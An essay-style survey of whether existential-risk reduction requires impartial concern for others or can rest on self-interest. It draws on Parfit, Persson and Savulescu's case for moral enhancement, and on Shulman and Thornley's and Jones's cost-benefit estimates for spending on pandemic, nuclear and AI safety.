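# Does responding to existential risk require impartial concern, or is self-interest enough?

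## What the question asks and the terms it uses

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Philosophers disagree about how much people must care about others to respond well to these risks. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu hold that humanity will not survive its own technology unless people come to care more about strangers and future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports far more prevention even if only the present generation matters.

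Suppose that a new technology has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone within twenty years. A forty-year-old woman with two small children cares about her own life and theirs, and about nobody else's. Governments propose a levy of $100 per person worldwide to pay for safeguards that would cut the risk from 10% to 5%. She would pay $300 for herself and her children, and each of them would have a chance of survival five percentage points higher, so she has a reason to support the levy. Now suppose that the levy is replaced by a voluntary fund. If every dollar reduces the risk equally, her $300 would lower it by about two chances in a hundred billion. It is much less clear that she has a reason to give, although the danger and her feelings about it are the same.

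The figures are invented, but some writers on AI say that people really face a situation like hers. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, pointed out that AI with goals hostile to human interests might kill "you and everyone you know", not just descendants in the year 30,000. The example also leaves out any benefits the technology might bring her. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives such benefits great weight. He compares building AI far more capable than people to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

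### Four circles of concern

The woman's concern reaches a little beyond herself. Other people's reaches further, and four widening circles cover most of the positions in the debate.

| Whose good counts | Name of the concern | What is lost if everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself | Self-interest | One's own remaining years |
| Those one is attached to, such as children, friends and compatriots | Partiality | Their remaining years as well |
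| Everyone alive | Impartial concern for the living | The remaining years of about eight billion people |
| Everyone who could ever live | Impartial concern for all possible people | All of that, and every good life that would have followed |

Self-interest and partiality often support the same action, since a mother suffers when her children do, but they are different. In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) observed that acting on a desire for something other than one's own happiness will sometimes make one less happy. A mother who gives her child the last place in a shelter acts from partiality and against her self-interest. Strictly, then, the woman in the example is not self-interested, and an argument that appeals to her love for her children goes beyond self-interest.

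Impartial concern is caring about people's good regardless of their relation to oneself. This definition leaves open which people are included. One person might be impartial among the eight billion people now alive and give no weight to anyone else, while another might also include people who may live in a thousand years, or may never live at all. Both would call themselves impartial, so the term is ambiguous unless its user specifies which people it covers.

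Philosophers also describe this division as one between person-affecting and impersonal views. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts the good lives that would never exist if humanity ended. Bostrom makes nearly the same distinction, and notes that each person's risk of dying stands out from the person-affecting perspective, while existential risk becomes a central concern from the impersonal one.

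Fewer future people will exist "whatever we choose" than one might expect. A large public policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after some generations it changes who is alive. Parfit concluded that a reckless energy policy might cause a catastrophe in the distant future and yet be worse for no one, because the victims would never have existed without it. He was sure there was a moral objection to such a policy, but admitted that he had not found the principle behind it.

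### Parfit's three outcomes

The end of humanity is bad whichever of the four circles we use, but the circles differ on how much worse it is than a disaster that leaves some people alive. Near the end of his book, Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Peace is plainly the best and the 100% war the worst. Parfit asks whether the difference is greater between peace and the 99% war or between the two wars. He thought most people would say the former, but he believed the difference between the two wars is very much greater.

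A self-interested person who is as likely as anyone else to survive faces a 99% chance of death in the lesser war and a 100% chance in the greater. Her children face the same odds. Someone who cares equally about everyone alive would count 7.92 billion deaths out of eight billion people in the lesser war, and another 80 million in the greater. On each of these counts, the lesser war causes nearly as much loss as the greater.

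The verdict reverses for someone who counts everyone who could ever live, because 80 million survivors can have descendants, while the 100% war would prevent all future generations. Parfit wrote that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a day, the part so far would take up a fraction of a second.

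He expected support from two groups with little else in common. Classical utilitarians would mourn the happiness that future people would have had. The second group cares little about total happiness and values the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. The highest achievements in these areas would probably lie in the future. This group does not fit neatly into any of the four circles, because its members would regret the unfinished work more than the loss of anyone's welfare.

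The size of the gap matters when the money could be spent on something else. Alexander gives the example of a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and removing a 1% chance of a war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and someone who counts only the living has no reason to prefer either. Someone who also counts the unborn will choose to remove the risk of war without hesitation. Alexander adds that real choices are rarely like this, and he thinks the two ways of counting rarely lead to different decisions.

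Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about public opinion in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They gave a British sample a version of his comparison in which the lesser catastrophe killed 80% of people. This should have made people more likely to agree with Parfit, since the step to extinction now added a fifth of the deaths instead of a hundredth. Even so, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought that this step made the greater difference. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers reminded people that survivors could go on to a long future, and to 77% when they told them that the survivors' descendants would have a world "better than today in every conceivable way". In an American sample, the figures were 19%, 39% and 67%. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect what comes later.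 The reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers had in mind, but many people seem at least willing to count future lives once somebody mentions them.

Parfit's 99% war would be a global catastrophe, which is an event that kills billions of people, whether or not humanity recovers. Shulman and Thornley set the threshold at 5 billion deaths. Such a war need not be an existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. This includes a collapse that people survive but can never recover from, but not a terrible war followed by recovery. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so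 the catastrophe is extinction that comes too early.

The two categories can differ greatly in likelihood. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 0.1%. These are Ord's judgements, not measured frequencies. If they are roughly right, the risk that matters to the woman with two children is about fifty times the smaller figure. The smaller figure matters more to someone whose main concern is the unborn, but even a war that humanity survived could harm the unborn by leaving humanity weaker when the next disaster came.

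Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. In a reply to Alexander, the philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes it from strong longtermism, which makes the interests of future generations *the* key priority of our time. Longtermists usually take an impersonal view of extinction, but the two positions are distinct. Shulman and Thornley note that some longtermists prioritize preventing future suffering over ensuring that future generations exist. MacAskill worries that people could keep control of AI and use it to make bad values permanent, which could happen without anyone dying early.

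### Policy, reasons and motives

The levy and the fund ask different things of the woman, and "is self-interest enough?" can be a question about either. It can also be a question about her psychology. The debate often runs three questions together:

- **Policy.** Does self-interest justify precautions that apply to everyone and that everyone helps to pay for?
- **Reasons.** Does it give each person, company or state a reason to act, given what the others are likely to do?
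- **Motives.** Does it in fact move them?

Answering yes to the question of policy does not mean that the answer to the question of reasons is also yes. In Parfit's example, a man has a reason to move because a rock is about to fall on him and he wants to live. The woman facing an existential risk wants to live just as much, but she cannot step out of the way. Only a great many people acting together can remove the danger, and they can do so without her.

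A collective action problem arises when everyone gains if all contribute, but each person does better by not contributing. Shulman and Thornley say that reducing catastrophic risk is such a problem for individuals, because many people would benefit from a safer world but few have a self-interested reason to work for one.

The question of reasons may have a different answer for a company or a state. A state that pays for safeguards, or a company that decides whether to release a dangerous product, can sometimes change the risk noticeably by itself. Either can also have rivals who may gain from whatever it gives up.

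Motives are also a separate matter, because people do not reliably do what is good for them. Parfit calls this failure great imprudence when the stakes are high, and describes it as always sad and often tragic. People also act against their interests on purpose. David Hume had implied that people will choose self-interest when it conflicts with morality, but Parfit answered that countless people have done what they thought right while believing that it would be worse for them. So the woman might ignore a good reason to act, or act without a self-interested reason.

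A consideration can even motivate people without justifying anything. Parfit argued that a reckless energy policy may be worse for no one, but he remarked that this argument should be kept from the officials who decide about nuclear power, because they would be more likely to choose rightly if they falsely believed the policy was against the interests of its future victims.

Surveys can mislead on this point if readers treat an opinion about policy as a motive. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that the median American in their samples put the chance of extinction within about a century at 5%. Yet when asked to rank eight aims for society, Americans placed reducing that risk sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. But these rankings are about society's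 priorities, and someone who ranks reducing extinction risk first may still do nothing about it.

The three questions matter for moral enhancement, the proposal to improve people's moral dispositions by biomedical or other means. If self-interest cannot justify the precautions even as a policy for all, people may need wider sympathies before they will want them. If it justifies the policy but gives nobody a reason to contribute, either a disposition to do one's fair share or a law compelling everyone to contribute might be enough. If people have good reasons but ignore them, they lack foresight or self-control, which many would not call a moral failing, although Parfit argued that great imprudence is morally wrong.

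It also matters which disposition changes. Parfit imagined a society whose members could see one another's intentions. If all of them became trustworthy, everyone would be better off, because they could make agreements and rely on them. If each instead became disposed to carry out his own threats and ignore other people's, each might gain from his own change whatever the others did, yet all might end up worse off than if nobody had changed.

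## The case that survival requires more impartial concern

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu want to strengthen people's altruism and sense of justice. By altruism they mean a concern that others should feel good rather than suffer, and by a sense of justice, roughly, the desire to do what one thinks fair. They first made their case in a 2008 paper on the dangers of making people cleverer by drugs or genetic changes, and turned it into a book, *Unfit for the Future*, four years later. They call in the book for people to care more both about everyone alive and about future generations. They do not expect anyone to care as much about strangers as about the people close to them.

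Their main argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. It is easier to harm people than to benefit them.
2. Technology multiplies the power to harm and puts it into more hands.
3. Human concern evolved for small groups and the near future.
4. In a large group, self-interested people have no reason to restrain themselves for the common good.
5. Democracies share the limits of their voters, so they will not pass the laws that would restrain everyone.
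6. So people need more altruism and a stronger sense of justice if worthwhile life on Earth is to be safe.

### Why harming is easier

Anyone with a car could kill several people today by driving into a crowd, but few drivers will ever have the chance to save as many. Persson and Savulescu explain in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that a person can save others only when their lives are under a threat he happens to be able to stop, whereas he could kill on almost any day.

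The article responds to the British bioethicist John Harris, who called the claim "manifestly absurd" and cited vaccines, which keep saving lives indefinitely. Persson and Savulescu reply that smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, and that eradicating it took a ten-year campaign in every country. A deliberate release of a modified virus could kill as many people much faster, and spreading a disease takes less medical knowledge than developing a vaccine. They compare a life to a house of cards, which collapses if almost any card is removed.

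They call the worst case ultimate harm, meaning an act that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. There is no matching ultimate benefit, because stopping one such act does not prevent the next. Ultimate harm only partly overlaps with existential catastrophe. If humanity died out and animals with good lives survived, that would be an existential catastrophe but not ultimate harm. The same is true if a civilisation permanently lost its prospects while its members still had lives worth living.

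Persson and Savulescu say that a few states gained the power to destroy the world when they acquired nuclear weapons around the middle of the last century. They expect many more people, "perhaps millions", to gain it in this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. They give no calculation for that number. Their view of nuclear war is also bleaker than Toby Ord's, whose estimates imply that one would probably not be an existential catastrophe. But their argument requires only that the power exists and is spreading.

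A catastrophe can also happen without anyone wanting it. William MacAskill is somewhat optimistic because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. *On the prospects of longtermism* (Persson and Savulescu, 2024) accepts his point about motives but replies that people also do harm by mistake, as a means to some smaller benefit for themselves and those close to them, or as a side effect of pursuing that benefit. If things can go wrong in many more ways than they can go right, accidents will tend to make the world worse.

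### Concern for a small circle

For most of human history, people lived in groups of no more than about 150. In *Unfit for the future*, a short article with the same title as the book, Savulescu and Persson (2012) trace several habits of mind to that way of life. People empathise with a few individuals who are near them or like them, and they care more about the immediate future than about what comes later. They also feel much more responsible for harm they cause alone than for harm they cause with many others.

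Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, add that sympathy does not grow with the number of victims. Seeing one person suffer can move people as much as seeing a crowd suffer, and more than reading about the suffering of millions. They think natural selection explains these habits, because morality helped small groups cooperate in competition with other groups. This explanation is a hypothesis, but the habits are familiar even if it is wrong.

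It is less clear how fixed this neglect of future people is. In the experiment by Schubert and colleagues, people were much more willing to take the long future into account after a simple reminder of it, so part of the neglect seems to be inattention. Persson and Savulescu could answer that the reminder changed a judgement but did not require anyone to give anything up.

### The herdsmen

Persson and Savulescu use the tragedy of the commons, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin described in 1968, to model how a group ruins itself. The herdsmen of a village share a pasture. If they keep grazing as many cattle as they do now, the pasture will fail, and they and their families will eventually starve. Almost all of them must cut back to save it.

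Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 herdsmen and the pasture survives only if at least 90 cut back. Each herdsman's choice matters only if exactly 89 of the others cut back, because with fewer the pasture fails anyway and he gives up grazing for nothing, and with more it is safe without him. If cutting back means giving up the value of two cows, and a healthy pasture is worth fifty cows to him, self-interest favours restraint only if he thinks his chance of being decisive is above 4%.

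Persson and Savulescu (2012), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, a chapter of their book, say that restraint is rational for a herdsman only if he has good reason to think enough others will join in, and especially if they will fall short without him. It is in his self-interest to keep grazing if he doubts that enough will join in, or if he is sure that more than enough will. Even in a small village, they think, each man usually has a stronger self-interested reason to graze than to hold back.

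Herdsmen in a village can still overcome this because they know and like one another, can see who cheats, and will need each other's help next year. Millions of strangers have no particular concern for each other, cannot check who is free riding, and do not depend on each other's help. They are also hard to shame, because each person's share of the damage is too small to notice.

Persson and Savulescu also believe that when the group is very large, each man's effect on the pasture becomes imperceptible, and no definite number of reductions would make the pasture safe. They conclude that he then has no altruistic reason to cut back, and even less of a self-interested one. Only a sense of fairness can move him, because he thinks it would be wrong to live off other people's sacrifices. But he will think this only if he believes that enough others are making sacrifices, and his sense of fairness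 will be weaker if he does not know them.

They give up on altruism too quickly. If they were right, more impartial concern would be useless where self-interest fails, and people would need only a stronger sense of fairness. But in the voluntary fund described earlier, a $300 gift lowered the risk of extinction by about two chances in a hundred billion. This is worth almost nothing to the woman and her two children, but across eight billion people it amounts to about 0.15 of a life, or one life saved on average for every $2,000. Someone who cared equally about everyone alive would have an excellent reason to give. So where each contribution changes the odds slightly, the case for impartial concern is stronger than its own defenders think.

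Persson and Savulescu also want people to stop tying responsibility to causation. They imagine a machine that will kill a man if at least 51 of 100 voters are in favour. It counts the votes in random order and stops once it has found 51 on one side. If 75 people vote for death, 24 of their votes go uncounted and play no part in killing him. Persson and Savulescu hold that all 75 voters are equally responsible, and that so are all the herdsmen who kept grazing their animals on the ruined pasture, even if none of them individually made a difference. Someone who believed this could no longer excuse himself by saying his share was too small to matter, though the belief would move him only if he minded being to blame.

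### Voters and the law

The herdsmen could agree on a law that punishes anyone who grazes too many cattle. They would then not need to trust one another's goodwill or care about anyone else. Persson and Savulescu do not dispute that punishment works on selfish people, but they doubt whether a democracy would pass such a law when the people it protects are poor foreigners and later generations. Tough measures are unlikely to win a politician a second term, and powerful industries will oppose them.

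Defenders of democracy sometimes appeal to the jury theorem, which says that if voters judge independently and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority in a large electorate is almost certain to be right. With 10,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Savulescu and Persson argue that, by the same reasoning, a large electorate is almost certain to choose wrongly if bias makes each voter slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

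Whether a vote is wrong depends on whose good the policy should serve. A voter who rejects a fuel tax because it would mostly help Bangladesh in 2100 may have judged her own interests correctly. Her vote is wrong only by a standard that also counts the interests of people in Bangladesh. Her bias towards the near future could also lead her to misjudge her own interests, but her limited sympathy for others matters only when a good policy takes from voters and gives to others.

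### The few who want to do harm

So far the argument has concerned people who mean no harm, but the 2008 paper gave more attention to people who intend it. Harris (2011), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes its main claims, including that scientific progress makes it increasingly possible for small groups, or even single individuals, to harm millions, and that a huge population is bound to include some people who want to, even if they are a tiny fraction. If one person in a million had such a wish, 8,000 people would have it today.

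Self-interest offers little protection against attackers who are ready to die in their own attacks, since neither punishment nor the disaster itself will deter them. Appeals to their concern for others will not work either, because they have so little of it.

It does not follow that everyone else must care more. Raising the average person's sympathy would do little good if the 8,000 did not change. Persson and Savulescu themselves observe that hundreds of lives depend on pilots, doctors and chefs, and that laws and security measures keep them from misusing their position. These safeguards do not depend on such workers caring about the people they serve. The woman with two children also has a selfish reason to want dangerous laboratories locked and guarded, and she would pay taxes for it.

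Harris objected that stupidity and incompetence are as dangerous as wickedness. Persson and Savulescu agreed, but said they had claimed only that moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger, not that it is sufficient. But guarding the weapons might remove much of the danger without any moral enhancement. Their best answer to this is the forecast that millions of people will have the means of destruction. No government could watch that many people as closely as it watches pilots.

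Even then, the remedy might change what people do without changing how they feel. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, discuss an imaginary computer, the God Machine, that predicts people's decisions and blocks only those to commit atrocities. Most people would never notice it. They have also suggested that biomedical treatment may be the only feasible way to make psychopaths care about others, but this too would affect only a few people. Wider sympathy across the population might make accomplices harder to find, but the existence of a dangerous minority does not show that such sympathy is necessary.

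### Would reasoning or institutions be enough?

Harris accepts that people should become morally better, but he thinks they must do so largely by reasoning better. He says, for example, that education and argument can defeat racism without changing human biology. He also fears that using medical treatment to change people's motives would take away their freedom to do wrong. In his view, freedom lies in being able to know what is good and still choose whether to do it.

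*Getting Moral Enhancement Right* replies that this gap between knowing what is right and doing it is the problem. Harris himself admits that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should, and more knowledge will not help someone who already knows what they should do. As for freedom, people with better motives would act for the same reasons as the most moral people today, and nobody thinks those people are unfree.

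The herdsmen also count against Harris, but for a different reason. They are neither weak-willed nor mistaken in their reasoning. A cleverer herdsman could better work out whether his chance of being decisive is above or below 4%, but in a large group it would still be in his interest to keep grazing. Better reasoning would save the pasture only if it changed what the herdsmen cared about or led the village to adopt a law.

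Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, distinguishes making morality better from making people more eager to be moral. Someone with mistaken principles may do more damage if he becomes more eager to act on them. Persson and Savulescu reply that effective moral enhancement requires moral reasoning. In 2024 they added that people may also need to get better at predicting the consequences of their actions. Whether reasoning is enough by itself remains in dispute.

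The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think that Persson and Savulescu underrate institutions. They compare hostility to outsiders with the armour of certain water fleas, which grow it only if they detect chemical traces of a predator. People, they argue, become hostile when their surroundings suggest that outsiders are a threat, for instance through disease, scarcity or violence. They argue that concern widens in safe and prosperous societies, and point to human rights and laws against cruelty to animals, which came about without any change in human biology.

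Persson and Savulescu agree that conditions matter, but they reply that behaviour lags behind laws and declarations. Decades ago the United Nations asked rich countries to give 0.7% of GDP to reduce global inequality, and few do. Persson and Savulescu also argue that safety does not remove every kind of partiality, since favouritism towards family and friends thrives in palaces, where nobody is short of anything.

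Persson and Savulescu (2019) made the third reply in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, which responds to Buchanan and Powell's book *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that when hostility fades, only trade may replace it. People can deal peacefully with outsiders who have something to offer without thinking that those outsiders matter in themselves. But future people have nothing to offer, since no one can cooperate with them.

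This last reply is convincing when applied to future people, but much less so when applied to the living. If two groups can destroy each other, each has a selfish reason to keep the peace, even if neither values the other's members for their own sake. Self-interest might then be enough for survival, although keeping the peace for selfish reasons would not be the moral progress that Buchanan and Powell describe.

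The two sides also disagree less than their tone suggests. In 2017 Persson and Savulescu called partiality "surely hard-wired" but described biomedical treatment as only one of several means of improvement. In 2019 they said that reasoning and imagination could widen people's sympathies further than Buchanan and Powell allowed. Buchanan and Powell do not object in principle to biomedical means. Their case is mostly about how to widen concern, so even if they are right, people may still need more of it. Critics also argue that moral enhancement is self-defeating, because the people who need it would have to choose it.

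### How far the case depends on climate change

In 2012 Savulescu and Persson named two major threats, climate change and war. The second half of their argument relies mostly on climate change. They wrote that the damage would probably not become serious until the end of the century, and that neither the present generation nor its children would benefit from drastic action now. They also expected most of the suffering to fall on poor countries in the South, though rich countries had produced the most emissions. On those assumptions, a person today has no reason to give up flying for her own sake or her children's. Her reason could come only from concern for strangers and later generations.

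Lewis Coyne objects that the ecological crisis is more complicated than Persson and Savulescu suppose, and that more is at stake in moral enhancement than its advocates claim. He draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who brought bioethics, technology and the environment into a single theory. Persson and Savulescu's chapter covers other problems besides warming, including species loss, oil depletion, water shortages and soil erosion, but it models them all on a village pasture where the herdsmen who overgraze are the ones who starve. This model differs in one important respect from their account of climate change, in which most of the polluters escape the worst effects and other people suffer them.

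These two cases need different remedies. The herdsmen could each vote for an enforced limit on grazing out of self-interest, because it would leave them all better off. But the polluters would have to care about someone else to vote for an enforced limit on emissions, since it would make them worse off, at least within their lifetimes.

A near danger that threatens everyone, like the one-in-ten chance of extinction within twenty years described earlier, is much more like the pasture than the climate. The first two premises still hold, because destruction remains easier than protection whoever the victims are. The third matters less, because the woman does not need to sympathise with distant people when her own children are in danger. Her bias towards the near future could still mislead her, since it affects how people look after themselves as well as how they treat others, and twenty years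 seems far off to someone with bills due this month.

The premise about large groups still holds. The herdsmen ruin the pasture even though their own lives depend on it. A shared danger does not solve the problem if each person must decide alone whether to contribute. But the premise about democracy loses most of its support. Persson and Savulescu doubted that voters would accept sacrifices for other people's benefit, but voters facing this danger would be protecting themselves. The woman already has a reason to support a levy that everyone must pay.

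Self-interest may also fall short when one person can profit by putting everyone at risk. Suppose a man could make a fortune from a technology that had a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, including him. He might accept the risk to his own life, as people do when they take dangerous jobs for high pay. But he would be imposing the same risk on eight billion others, which amounts to 800,000 deaths on average. If he cared equally about everyone alive, that would stop him. The others could also stop him with a law, and self-interest would give them enough reason to want one.

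## The case that self-interest is enough

Other writers argue that self-interest is reason enough to act on existential risk. They say a catastrophe could come soon enough to kill people alive today, and that anyone who understood this would want strong precautions for her own sake. Scott Alexander applies the argument to persuasion, and Shulman and Thornley apply it to government budgets. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses it to work out what share of its income a country should spend on making AI safer.

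### Leading with the danger to the listener

Alexander was writing for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them were then presenting AI safety as a longtermist cause, starting with the question of whether people in the distant future matter as much as the listener does. Alexander thought this step was unnecessary. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Transformative AI would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. On that forecast, most people under fifty could expect to be alive when it came.

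Listeners don't need to accept a controversial theory about future people to worry that AI might kill them. Those who object will probably say the danger is not real, and Alexander thinks that is the right thing to argue about. He says the same of the other risks. The typical pandemic or nuclear project that longtermists fund is meant to prevent a disaster in the next 10 to 30 years.

He thinks counting future people rarely changes a decision, but he names two exceptions. One is work that raises economic growth by a hundredth of a per cent, which adds up only over many centuries. The other is slow efforts to improve a civilisation's values.

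In a comment on Alexander's post, MacAskill doubted that fear for oneself is the better way to persuade people. The research group Rethink Priorities had tested messages on the educated public and found that longtermism did about as well as existential risk. One of the most popular messages was that your children or grandchildren may well face a catastrophe, which appeals to partiality toward family more than to self-interest. Asked how much governments should prepare for each of about ten risks, respondents ranked AI last. These tests predate ChatGPT, so the ranking may have changed since.

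MacAskill agreed that self-interest supports much more prevention. He wrote that a sane world would do far better on catastrophic risk "even if everyone only cared about the next 20 years". But he worried that this support was fragile, because people who had joined out of fear for their own lives would have no reason to stay if AI progress slowed and the danger became more distant.

### The value of a statistical life

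Economists typically value small reductions in the risk of death by what people would pay for them. Suppose that 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life, though it is not a price at which anyone would agree to die.

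Government agencies estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by observing what they do. Shulman and Thornley mention spending on bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags, and the extra pay workers get for servicing nuclear reactors or flying new planes. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

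This method suits an argument from self-interest because it starts from what people will pay to protect themselves. But it does not measure pure self-interest, since a roofer who wants extra pay for dangerous work may be thinking of his family. The figures also come from small risks and may not apply to large ones. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death probably does not have $1 million to avoid a one-in-ten chance.

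### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley base their estimate of the risk mainly on Toby Ord's figures for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% risk of catastrophe. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% per decade.

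If such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's fewer than nine billion people, and everyone is equally exposed, an American's risk of dying in it over the next decade is at least 5/9 of the 1.85% chance that it happens, or 1.03%. Some Americans will die of other causes first, which lowers the average to about 1%, roughly ten times their risk of dying in a car accident.

They then propose a ten-year programme that would cost the US government less than $400 billion. It includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. They expect it to lower the risk of catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

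| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death (5/9 of 0.1 points) | 0.055 percentage points |
| American lives saved on average, out of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Share that goes to Americans alive in 2025 (about 80%) | $517 billion |
| Cost of the programme | $400 billion |

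Most of these inputs make their conclusion harder to reach. They use the lowest official value of a life and the highest official discount rate, and they assume that the government pays the full cost at the start while the benefit arrives only at the end. They also ignore deaths in other countries. With the main official value of a life, a 3% discount rate and a cut of 0.5 points, which they think more realistic, the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

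The programme would cost about $1,200 per American and give each living American protection worth almost $1,600 on average. Shulman and Thornley conclude that "even entirely self-interested Americans have reason to hope" for such a policy, though people can hope for a policy without doing anything to bring it about.

The items they list would cost about $320 billion, of which about $300 billion is for pandemics and only $10 billion each is for AI and nuclear risk. The case for the pandemic spending does not depend on forecasts of an unprecedented disaster. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than these measures would cost per year. For AI, the $10 billion would be worth it to living Americans if it lowered the risk of catastrophe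 by about 0.002 percentage points, or one chance in 50,000.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that a policy based on the interests of living people would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad. The first policy would already include the most effective precautions, and additional ones would achieve less. For example, if an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading, and a 10% chance of destroying humanity's prospects if it spreads, the total risk is 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but then halving the other removes only another quarter of a point.

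The main exception is refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. They would save very few people alive today, so self-interest gives almost no reason to build them. Shulman and Thornley would fund them according to what citizens are willing to pay out of moral commitment. They think $5 a year from each American, or $1.65 billion a year in total, would be enough for extensive refuges. On this account, a little concern for the unborn is still needed.

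### Jones's model

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans cut economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones points out that many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. He treats the comparison cautiously, because the pandemic was short and nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he found that it would have been worth giving up 28% of GDP to avoid a disease with a death rate of 0.44%.

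A more important limit of the comparison here is that paying for AI safety research doesn't give a person the private protection that staying at home did in 2020. Staying at home immediately lowered her own risk, whatever her neighbours did.

Jones therefore uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger comes within twenty years, that works out to roughly 5% of income a year. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, and spending may remove only part of it.

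To allow for this, Jones imagines one person who stands for the whole country. She has an income y and spends x of it on safety, which leaves c = y − x to consume. The risk of extinction, δ(x), falls as she spends more. If she survives, the rest of her life has a present value of V. She chooses x to make the following as large as possible, where u is the satisfaction she gets from consumption:

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × V

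Another dollar for safety costs her u′(c), the satisfaction she would have got from consuming it. In return she gains −δ′(x) × V, which is the fall in risk multiplied by the value of surviving. She should keep spending until the two are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × V

Now multiply both sides by x and divide them by u′(c) × c. The left side becomes x/c. If s is the share of income she spends on safety, x/c is the same as s/(1 − s). On the right, let η be the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, so that −δ′(x) × x equals η × δ. The result is:

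s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V/(u′(c) × c)

The ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the effectiveness of that spending times the risk times the value of a life, measured in years of consumption. Jones uses cautious numbers. He assumes an effectiveness of 0.01, so that spending 1% more would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. He sets the risk at 1% and the value of a life at $10 million, about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. Safety spending should then be 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, of consumption.

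His fuller model allows effectiveness to change as spending rises. At baseline, the risk is again 1%, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half, which would bring the risk down to 0.75%. If the catastrophe comes, it comes after ten years. Jones finds that the country should then spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year until that date, which would leave a risk of 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

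| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| Danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

The last row also counts a future generation as large as the present one, with each new life worth twice the remaining life of an average American today. This triples what is at stake. Every other row counts only people alive now.

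Since these inputs are very uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values. The risk, for example, ranged from 0% to 2%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he allowed a risk of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and only 12.8% of the runs gave zero. In the version the University of Chicago Press published in 2025, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

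### When the best amount is zero

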